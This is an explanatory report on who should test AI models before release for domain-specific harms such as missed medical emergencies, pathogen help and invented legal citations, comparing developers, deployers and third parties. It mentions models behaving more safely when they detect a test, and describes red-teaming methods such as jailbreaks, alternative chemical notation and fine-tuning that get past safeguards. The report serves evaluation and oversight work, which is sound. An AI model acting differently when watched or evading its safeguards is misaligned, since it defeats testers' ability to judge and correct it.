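# Who should test AI models for domain-specific harms before release

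## What a test for domain-specific harm involves and who could run it

A domain-specific harm is one that takes specialist knowledge to foresee or recognise, in a field such as medicine, law, virology or child protection. General-purpose AI models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, answer questions in all these fields, and a dangerous answer can read as smoothly as a sound one. Pre-deployment testing is meant to find dangerous answers before people rely on them.

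The developer, the deployer or a third party could do this testing. The developer trains the model and first releases it. The deployer uses the model in its own product or service, whether or not it built the application itself. A third party is any other tester, which could be a company, a non-profit, an academic group or a public body, meaning a government institution that tests or oversees testing, such as the UK AI Security Institute. For now, developers largely decide what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays for it and which results are made public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

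### Three examples

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people used it daily. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York then tested how well it handled triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The team wrote 60 patient scenarios from 21 specialties and ran each under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or access to insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each case. The chatbot rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than the physicians had. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, in an answer that would have seemed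 calm and well argued to a reader without medical training.

The size of that failure is disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply by other researchers, points out that the test forced the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and barred it from asking clarifying questions, restrictions that a patient at home would not impose. Specialist knowledge therefore matters for designing a test as well as for marking its answers.

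Help with a pathogen is harder to recognise. A layperson who reads a model's instructions for growing a virus cannot tell whether the steps would work in a laboratory, or whether they go beyond what a textbook offers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries. It notes that adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, may draw on experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It adds that the results are sensitive, because a record of the harmful output can itself show a route to misuse. A virologist who finds a working protocol in a model's output therefore probably cannot publish it, although a medical team can publish its failed triage cases.

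The third example is the invented legal citation. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court cases, lists *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on case law that ChatGPT had made up. By late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions about such material, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Products made for lawyers have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that gives error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Anyone with a case-law database can check whether a case exists, but judging whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it takes a lawyer. *Can AI reduce burdens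 on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, treats misrepresented cases as seriously as fabricated ones.

### Two moments that both count as "before deployment"

A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, often through an interface that other companies can connect to their own software. A deployer launches a product when it makes that product available to its customers, patients or staff. The launch can come months or years after the release, and testing before either one is pre-deployment testing.

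Before a model's release, testers have only the model, so they run model-level tests, which examine the model by itself. Before a product's launch, they can run system-level tests, which cover the whole product: the model, the instructions and data the deployer has added, the tools the model can call, and the users and staff around it. For legal citations, a model-level test might count how often the model invents a case. A system-level test would check whether a law firm's drafting tool, which might look up every citation before a lawyer sees it, still lets an invented one through.

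BSA, a software industry association, uses a bank to illustrate the division in *AI Developers and Deployers*. The developer of a system that sorts loan applications knows what data went into it, but doesn't meet applicants or approve loans. The bank, as the deployer, does both, so it is better placed to assess whether its lending is fair. The two roles can overlap. NTIA, a US government agency, notes in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a deployer also acts as a developer if it fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own material. Fine-tuning can reduce or increase the dangers in the original model. One company can also hold both roles from the start, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health.

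Kalkar and colleagues divide the timeline more finely, with possible checks on a model before release, on a product built on it, on a deployment in a particular setting, and on the system once it is in use. They also want every finding to be limited to a stated version, set of permitted uses and operating environment, and to lapse when these change. Under that rule, a hospital could not rely on a favourable result from another hospital, or on last year's result for this year's model. The need for a test also depends on the use. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check.

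### Three steps, possibly by different organisations

Stein and colleagues break any audit, a word they use broadly enough to cover model evaluations, into three steps. The tester develops the test, collects the evidence and judges it. For a test of domain-specific harm, the work is roughly this:

1. Developing the test means choosing a harm to look for, writing the questions or tasks, and fixing the ground truth, which is the answer or judgement against which someone will later score the model's output.
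2. Collecting evidence means running the model through those tasks and recording what it does. This can take a good deal of engineering, since the tester has to fit the test material to the model.
3. Judging the evidence means scoring the output, deciding whether the result calls for further tests or for changes to the model, and writing the report.

The Icahn team did all three steps for ChatGPT Health. Other industries often split the steps up. In US aviation, Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved in every step. For radio-frequency devices such as transmitters, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. In the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, public bodies and the operators' own staff both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

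Several groups could share the work of testing whether a model gives help with a pathogen. University virologists might write the tasks, the developer might run them on a model that nobody outside the company has seen, and a government institute might read the transcripts and judge the results. Each of the three could then correctly say it had tested the model.

### The candidate testers

Stein and colleagues sort auditors into four types according to who chooses them. The table gives the traits they draw from the auditing literature. They present these traits as idealised. In practice, for instance, a publicly appointed auditor may also sell consulting services to the company it audits.

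| Type of auditor | Independence | Staff and money | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the company's own staff | Shares the company's interests | Available at once, though dependent on company size | Knows the product in detail | Same as other staff |
| Selected by the company under test | Has a reason to be lenient, to win the next contract | A market that can grow quickly | Specialists | May need security clearance |
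| Publicly appointed: a private auditor that a public body chooses | Has to deliver quality to be chosen again | Slower, because of public tendering | Specialists | May need security clearance |
| Public body | Answers to public scrutiny | Slow to expand | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Clearances and legal powers |

The phrase "third party" fits every row of this table except the first. It covers both a consultancy that the developer hires for three weeks and a government laboratory with a legal right of entry. It also covers academic and civil society groups, which are not in the table. Stein and colleagues do not list these groups separately because they concentrate on audits that regulators demand, although they say the publicly appointed type could be extended to include them. An academic group does not need to be appointed to test a product that is already on sale.

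Most outside evaluators of the leading models have so far worked without access to the developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges close to those of employees, and that Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Several US states have passed or are considering laws on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would check AI systems against set criteria. All of these evaluators count as third parties, so readers can infer little from that label alone about what a tester can see or who can dismiss it.

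The table also has no row for the deployer, because Stein and colleagues cover only audits of the model's development and provision, not audits of products. A deployer that tests its own product would fit the scheme badly anyway, since it is an internal auditor of the product, with an interest in a prompt launch, but an outsider to the model inside it. The type "selected by the company under test" would also cover two kinds of tester, one hired by the developer and one by the deployer, and they would see different things. Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing among their four types, but anyone who applies it to a product has to add the deployer first.

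### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by staff at the developer Google DeepMind, does discuss the deployer. It starts from the safety engineering idea that harm comes from a component's interaction with the people and institutions around it, so nobody can establish safety from the component alone. It distinguishes three layers of evaluation, each adding context.

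Capability evaluation looks at the AI system and its technical parts, for example at how often its output contains factual errors. Human interaction evaluation looks at people using the system, to see whether it does its job when they use it, which groups it works less well for, and whether users trust it too much. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the effects on the larger system the AI becomes part of, which may be as large as an economy or a country's news media, or as small as the provision of care in one clinic. Testers can work on all three layers at once. Most of the evaluations identified in a survey in October 2023 were at the capability layer, and few were at the other two.

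Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for evaluating capabilities, because developers know most about what they build and have most control over it. They think application developers, which may be deployers or the software vendors that supply them, are best placed to study human interaction. These companies adapt the model to a use and may hold data on how customers behave, which also equips them for some work on the other two layers. Third parties such as governments, civic groups and organisations of users are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge of a field and, in the case of governments, a duty to take a long view of public safety.

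The assignment is not strict. Weidinger and colleagues see good reasons for independent auditors to evaluate capabilities too, and they say third parties may be well placed to study human interaction in high-stakes fields. They also note that the model developer and application developer are often the same company. They base the assignment on who has which expertise, data and infrastructure, and they do not compare tests that different parties ran on the same system.

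### A hospital group and its patients' messages

Suppose a hospital group receives thousands of written messages a day from patients. Medical assistants read them first and pass the worrying ones to a nurse or physician. The group wants a general-purpose model to do this first reading and label each message "urgent" or "routine". Staff would see urgent messages within minutes, while routine ones could wait until the next working day. The group did not train the model, but it would access the model over the internet, write the instructions, and connect it to parts of the patient record. The harm to test for is the model marking a message about a real emergency as routine.

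Real data suggest that this sorting is hard. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any AI output and found a hazard in 165 of them, or 8.2%. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59.1% of the real messages, against 19.5% of the 41 cases that physicians had scripted for comparison. None of the tools tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both caught at least 80% of the hazards and cleared at least 80% of the harmless messages. Several of the researchers work at a company, Waymark, and one of the systems they tested was already in use, so the study probably lies somewhere between a deployer's test and an academic one.

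In the hypothetical case, each candidate tester would start with different knowledge:

- The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model did in earlier medical tests, and when the next version will replace it. It has not seen the hospital's instructions or its patients' messages, and it may not know that anyone uses the model for triage.
- The hospital group, as deployer, has years of old messages and can look up what happened to the patients who sent them. It knows how its patients write, who is on duty at night and how long a routine message really waits. About the model it knows what the developer has published and what it can find out by trying.
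- A company that the developer hires would know the model as far as the developer opens it up, and perhaps rival models from earlier contracts. If the hospital hires the same company, it would see the messages and the staff at work, but it would know the model only from its answers.
- An academic group would know the research on triage and could build a test from data that it is free to share. Preum (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, did so at Dartmouth with 1,569 patient messages and more than 2,000 pairs, where the model has to pick the more urgent message of the two. The group would not know this hospital's instructions or staffing unless the hospital disclosed them.
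- A public body, or an auditor that it appoints, could know how several developers' models perform on the same test, and its legal powers might extend to results that the companies keep to themselves. It would know little about this hospital's inbox until it asked.

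## Domain expertise: choosing the harms to test for and writing the test

A triage nurse knows that indigestion with an aching jaw can mean a heart attack. A tester can use that knowledge only after someone has turned it into tasks that a model can get right or wrong, which takes roughly four steps. Specialists first write a harm model, which describes who could be harmed, how, and what the AI would contribute. They then turn it into tasks and decide which score would cause concern. Finally, they try the tasks on human experts, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

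### From a harm model to a test

The harm model could be short for the hospital group that wants a model to label patients' messages "urgent" or "routine". A patient writes in the evening that she has indigestion and her jaw aches. The model labels the message routine, nobody reads it before morning, and her heart attack goes untreated overnight. A medical assistant sorting the messages might have asked a nurse. A tester with no clinical experience would probably think of chest pain but might not think of jaw pain. Later steps don't correct this omission, because nobody writes tasks for a harm that isn't in the harm model.

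Harm models for deliberate misuse are less settled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that combines scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of each path's likelihood and severity. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, but they can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on best practice, although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers. They add that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts in a field. For example, a virologist may know which laboratory step most beginners fail at but have little idea how many people would attempt it.

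Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe the next step as turning the harm model into specific questions that a test can plausibly answer. If the harm model for a pathogen is that a beginner's experiments would fail and the AI would explain why, the tasks should be about failed experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argues in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that exam-style multiple-choice questions don't test this ability to explain failures. Laboratory work often depends on reading ambiguous results, frequently by eye, and on knowledge that people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

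Non-specialists tend to write textbook questions because they have only textbooks to work from. If the model does well on them, the tester may report a danger when the model has only given information that anyone could find in a library. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models, likewise warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only general microbiology. Specialists also know other ways to ask a question. For example, a chemist can write a compound in an alternative notation that the model's safeguards might not catch.

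Setting the score that would cause concern also takes knowledge of the field. Whether a triage model may miss one emergency in twenty depends on how many medical assistants miss now, and on how soon someone else would notice. A test can also be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that an already dangerous model fails it. A tester who doesn't set the score beforehand can explain away almost any result. Developers have been vague about their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores reflect what the policies commit to, and a company may do more in practice.

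Human experts' scores provide the baseline for judging a model's score. A model that gets 44% of the questions right has doubled the score of specialists who got 22%, though 44% would look like a failure without that comparison. The experts have to specialize in the subject being tested, since a plant virologist's score is little help in judging how hard a question on influenza is. An expert baseline shows only how the model's knowledge compares with the experts' knowledge. Testing whether the model changes what a beginner can do requires an uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model.

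Testers may also need specialists to mark the answers. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues observe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) that a novice reading a medical answer might notice its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right. Their company, Forum AI, interviews senior experts about specific model outputs, writes marking standards from the interviews, and has other experts use them to label answers. It then adjusts an automated judge until its verdicts match the labels. In a trial on AI news reporting, the adjusted judges beat unadjusted frontier models on every measure of source quality. Forum AI has an interest in that result, and raters are easier to find for news than for virology. If the finding holds elsewhere, though, a tester can't replace the specialists by asking one language model to mark another.

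### Developers hire specialists

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, shows how much medical expertise a developer can bring in. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, made up of 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

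The physicians' main contribution was the marking scheme. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with this one. Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. In a conversation about chest pain, for example, one criterion might add points for advice to call an ambulance, and another might deduct points for advice to wait and see. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

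OpenAI checked these automated verdicts against physicians' verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 model answers in the data for this check. The physicians sometimes disagreed with each other, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) leaves most of the variation in their verdicts unexplained.

OpenAI commissioned the test, supplied the grader, ran its own models and announced that they outperformed doctors. The test still exposed weaknesses in those models, so experts can evidently write a test that does this even when the developer is paying them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case, and that the models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for information they lacked.

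Outsiders have also checked some of the criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' own work, has 525 tasks that OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations. According to *MDIA* (2026), physicians' written answers scored 0.437 on it, against 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares its 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines, using a Google model and manual checks. It leaves out 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. Of the remaining 985, the guidelines supported 881, contradicted 28, and contained nothing relevant to 67. So the physicians' criteria mostly follow published medicine, but a model could lose points on a few of them for correct advice. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion carries more points than another. Without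 that explanation, an outside physician can't easily argue that the weights are wrong.

Because OpenAI published the criteria, others can apply them to products it does not make. *Does the Citation Matter?* uses them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. But outsiders can't use HealthBench to test for something its physicians did not write about. Shah, an outside researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, praised the physician-written criteria and noted that the benchmark concentrates on situations outside health systems. A hospital group that looked up a model's HealthBench score would learn how the model talks to people about their health, but not how often it classifies an emergency as routine.

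### Specialist third parties build their own tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the kind of laboratory troubleshooting that exam questions don't cover. The summary post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3, then the best model on the test, scored 43.8%. It also outscored 94% of the experts when given the same questions in their specialties.

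Those scores are now out of date, but developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam, a newer model, among the top performers. Beam probably scores well above the experts, since o3 had already scored about twice as high as they did. Once models outscore the experts, the expert baseline can no longer show when a new model has become more dangerous. Testers then need harder tasks or a different kind of evidence, and both take more of the specialists' time.

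The Beam report also shows that a developer can run only part of a test that others wrote. Beam's testers used only the text questions and left out the 172 of 279 that require images. The report warns against reading the result as a score on the full test. But the images matter because, as SecureBio points out, laboratory workers often interpret results by eye. A reader who saw only the score might think the developer had tested that skill.

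The same report lists a newer benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It also asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The newer test therefore seems closer to the harm, though neither measures whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

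Like HealthBench, these tests can still be used after the project that produced them ends. SecureBio did not need to know anything about Beam to write questions that Beam's developer could use. Outside specialists can contribute this way without seeing an unreleased model, if the developer chooses to run their test and reports which parts it ran.

### Deployers employ specialists for other work

A hospital group already employs physicians, nurses and medical assistants, and a law firm employs lawyers. A developer would otherwise have to recruit such people to test for many domain-specific harms. They also know the setting. For example, the hospital's nurses could say which symptoms their patients describe in slang and which kinds of message staff have overlooked before.

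A good nurse isn't necessarily a good test writer. She may recognise an emergency at once but find it hard to write a rule that another marker could apply. She may also write tasks about the cases her ward sees most often and leave out a rare condition that a specialist elsewhere would put first. Goldfarb and colleagues look for more than domain knowledge when they select experts. Candidates complete exercises on ambiguous cases so the company can see how they separate evidence from interpretation.

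The deployer's expertise is limited to its own work. No one would expect the hospital's triage staff to test whether the model can help with a pathogen, and few hospitals would have reason to. If testing is left to deployers, harms that don't come through a legitimate deployer, including most deliberate misuse, will go untested.

### Knowledge and material that few may lawfully hold

Companies can't always buy access to the knowledge they need for a test, because some of it is classified. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private companies struggle to develop tests at scale from such material, and can't develop them at all from the most sensitive material. Government testers can consult colleagues who hold the right clearances. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overstating the problem, since a biological test can cover methods and troubleshooting without requiring clearance.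 The Virology Capabilities Test takes this approach. The approach works when the harmless task requires much the same skill as the harmful one, and a specialist has to judge whether it does.

#### Nuclear weapons

To test its model Claude for nuclear weapons risks, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude (testing it adversarially) in a secure environment. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine.

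Anthropic and the NNSA used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or worrying. They tried it on more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA checked its labels, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Its accuracy was 96%, or about a dozen mistakes per 300 prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of conversations.

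The classifier monitors a model in use, so it is a safeguard rather than a pre-deployment test. Its development still shows how the two sides can divide the work on a test when only one is allowed to know the subject. The NNSA knew which answers would matter to a weapons programme, and Anthropic could build the software without learning why each indicator was on the list. However, Anthropic and everyone else have to take the list on trust. An academic group could repeat the Icahn team's triage study of ChatGPT Health, but it could not check whether the NNSA chose the right indicators.

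The arrangement also depends on the agency's willingness to take part. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. If the agency turned a developer down, that developer could not hire equivalent staff on the open market.

#### Child sexual abuse imagery

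A tester who asks an image model for child sexual abuse imagery, and gets it, has created illegal material. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* reports that criminal liability for making and possessing such material has kept developers in the UK from testing their models' safeguards. A harmless substitute is hard to find because the test must show whether the model will produce the illegal image.

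In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let "authorised testers" check models before release. According to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the proposal would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child abuse imagery online and has it taken down. The foundation had received 426 reports of AI-generated material in 2025, up from 199 the year before. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the measures did not go far enough.

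Parliament has since passed the measure as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the "technology testing defence" as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to hold image generators for purposes such as testing. A developer or charity can therefore rely on the defence only after ministers have made regulations and authorised that organisation. The new offence of making or possessing an AI generator of child abuse images was also not yet in force in August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

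The intelligence services and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, don't have to wait for an authorisation, because the Act gives them defences to the new offence. It also gives defences to people who assist Ofcom in its online safety work. The government gives developers and child protection charities as examples of authorised testers, but does not mention deployers. A company that builds a photo-editing app for teenagers on someone else's image model would have good reason to run such a test. Unless ministers authorise it too, it will have to rely on the developer's word or a charity's.

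### Who tests for which harms

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published later, to see who reports on which social impacts. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for its own model and for other companies' models. The review covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, unequal performance across groups and "sensitive content" such as hate speech.

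The reviewers scored each source on each topic from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the tester did. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the reviewers selected sources. A developer's release report got a zero for every topic it left out, whereas the reviewers found third-party papers by searching for those topics and included only peer-reviewed ones. The scores also measure reporting, so a developer that tested for bias but didn't publish the results would score zero on that topic.

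Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people from model developers help explain the pattern. Developers and third parties covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic, and interviewees linked companies' attention to it with fear for their reputation. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Ten interviews can't show how common such motives are, but they fit the review's finding that developers' reporting on bias has declined.

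Third parties also leave gaps, because they concentrate on popular models, mostly from the US and China, and can't measure what only the developer knows, such as the working conditions of the people who labelled its training data. The review leaves out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because they cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. The pattern may well be different in biosecurity, since developers do commission outside specialists there.

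### Whether developers can buy the expertise they lack

HealthBench suggests that a developer with enough money can buy most of the medical knowledge it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, describes third-party assessment as a young field in which few organisations can yet do rigorous work. Its report on approaches that members use or have considered lists three functions. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating them or asking whether the questions measure what biologists consider the real bottleneck. The second is robustness, in which outsiders examine the developer's safety claims with their own methods. The third is supplementation, in which they add skills or capacity that the developer's team lacks, most commonly specialised domain expertise, according to the forum.

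A developer can't always buy the expertise it needs. The nuclear and child-abuse cases show that some expertise is available only with a government's consent. The forum says that few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. A developer can pair a virologist with an engineer, but then each has to trust the other on the parts of the test outside their own field.

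A more basic limit is that the developer decides what the experts work on. When it asks biologists whether its questions capture the bottleneck for a biological weapon, it has already decided to test for biological weapons. When it hires physicians to write criteria for health conversations, it has already decided to test those conversations. Outsiders have more freedom in robustness work, since they choose the methods and may find risks that the internal team had not considered, but the developer still normally decides when to bring them in and for what. None of the forum's three functions is to ask specialists which harms to test for.

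Most of the 12 AI developers whose policies Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies tend to start from fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These policies deal only with catastrophic risks, so they do not show how developers choose which medical or legal harms to test for. But a developer with no process for finding new harms in the area it treats as most serious seems unlikely to have one for medical harms such as missed heart attacks.

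A developer could narrow this gap by hiring specialists before it settles the list of harms and asking them to write the harm models. A triage nurse might add slang descriptions of symptoms to the list, and a law librarian might add citations of real cases that do not support the claim being made. The developer would still decide which suggestions to test. If it prefers to leave a harm out, a test for that harm will probably have to come from someone who does not need its approval, such as a deployer with patients to protect, an academic group or a public body.

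## Access to the model: what each tester can see and change before release

If a model refuses to answer a virologist's question, she can't tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the knowledge or the developer's safeguards blocked the answer. How much more she can find out depends on her level of access, which AI researchers describe with three terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets her send questions and read answers. Grey-box access also shows her some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets her see and change all of them.

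### One biology test at four levels of access

Suppose a tester has 100 questions about why attempts to grow a dangerous virus fail, and virologists answer 30 of them correctly. The scores in this example are invented, but the techniques are real. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these techniques by the access they need.

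The tester begins with the product that the public will use, which answers 8 questions correctly and refuses 85. The refusals come from the developer's training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, and from classifiers that screen the questions and answers. The score of 8 therefore describes the model and these safeguards together. It shows roughly what a casual user would get, but not what someone could get with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards.

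The developer then switches off the classifiers and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. The score rises to 45, taking the model from well below the virologists to well above them, even though the tester still has only black-box access. The tester sees just the answers, perhaps with the reasoning the model writes first.

Next, the tester fine-tunes the model on a few hundred solved laboratory problems, and the score reaches 60. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that questions alone do not. Users could do the same wherever a developer sells fine-tuning as a service or lets people download the model. At this level of access, the tester may also see the probability the model gave each possible next word. These probabilities show how close the model came to a right answer, so the tester can repeat each question fewer times.

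Finally, the developer gives the tester access to the model's internals. The tester compares the internal activity behind right and wrong answers and finds ten wrong answers where the activity resembles that behind the right ones. The score stays at 60, but the tester has some reason to think that the model can do better. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave more safely in the tests. It argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access.

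A developer might release the model with ordinary precautions if it saw only the 8, but might restrict who can use the model for biology if it saw the 60.

### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They can show that a failure exists by finding a dangerous answer, but they can't rule out failures, however many safe answers they get. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers who can't separate the model from its filters can't tell which of them failed.

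White-box access gives the tester better ways to search for failures. A program can calculate how small changes to the input would change the output, and use this to find inputs that break the safeguards. The tester can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users' political views. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. A hospital could check in the same way whether the model's internal activity reveals a patient's insurance. If it does, that wouldn't prove that the insurance affects the model's advice.

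*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that the same method works on any model, that this access exposes fewer of the developer's secrets, and that the model's answers show how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when a tester needs more access.

The access a tester needs probably depends largely on how the harm would happen. In the pathogen case, the person asking is trying to get round the safeguards, so the tester has to try too, with the strongest tools available. Patients who write to a hospital aren't trying to get round safeguards, and their messages go through the finished product, so the tester should use that product rather than the helpful-only version. Casper and colleagues would reply that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that people only ever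 use as a black box. But they also note that white-box attacks on language models often produce text that humans can't read, and no patient would send such a message. A hospital with a limited budget would probably find more missed emergencies by testing more real messages than by running white-box attacks.

Testers also need what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which is information about the model, including its training data, the developer's methods and the results of the developer's own tests. If testers knew that the developer had removed virology papers from the training data, they would find a low score on the 100 questions easier to believe. The developer's code can also save testers weeks, because fine-tuning a model well requires settings that the developer has already worked out.

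If a report names only the access level, readers can't be sure what the tester did. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. In the virus example, the 8 and the 45 both count as "black-box".

### How much time and access outside testers have had

The developer has every level of access and can test each version of the model from early in training until release. It also decides when outsiders may start testing.

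Outside testers have often had only days to examine a model before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than that. They report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. They also describe the time given for Sonnet 4.5, whose evaluators included the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, as less than a week.

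In three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems. They usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. This is a particular problem in specialist fields, where writing a good test takes months. A team that starts without a finished virology test will probably use a public one, which the developer could have run itself.

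Most outside testers have had black-box access, although some have also been able to read the model's reasoning. Government institutes have had more access for some tests of safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their classifiers and told them how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was useful to METR, but it had to take the statement on trust.

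As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a private model. They worked from published documents, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. But *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, also concludes that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

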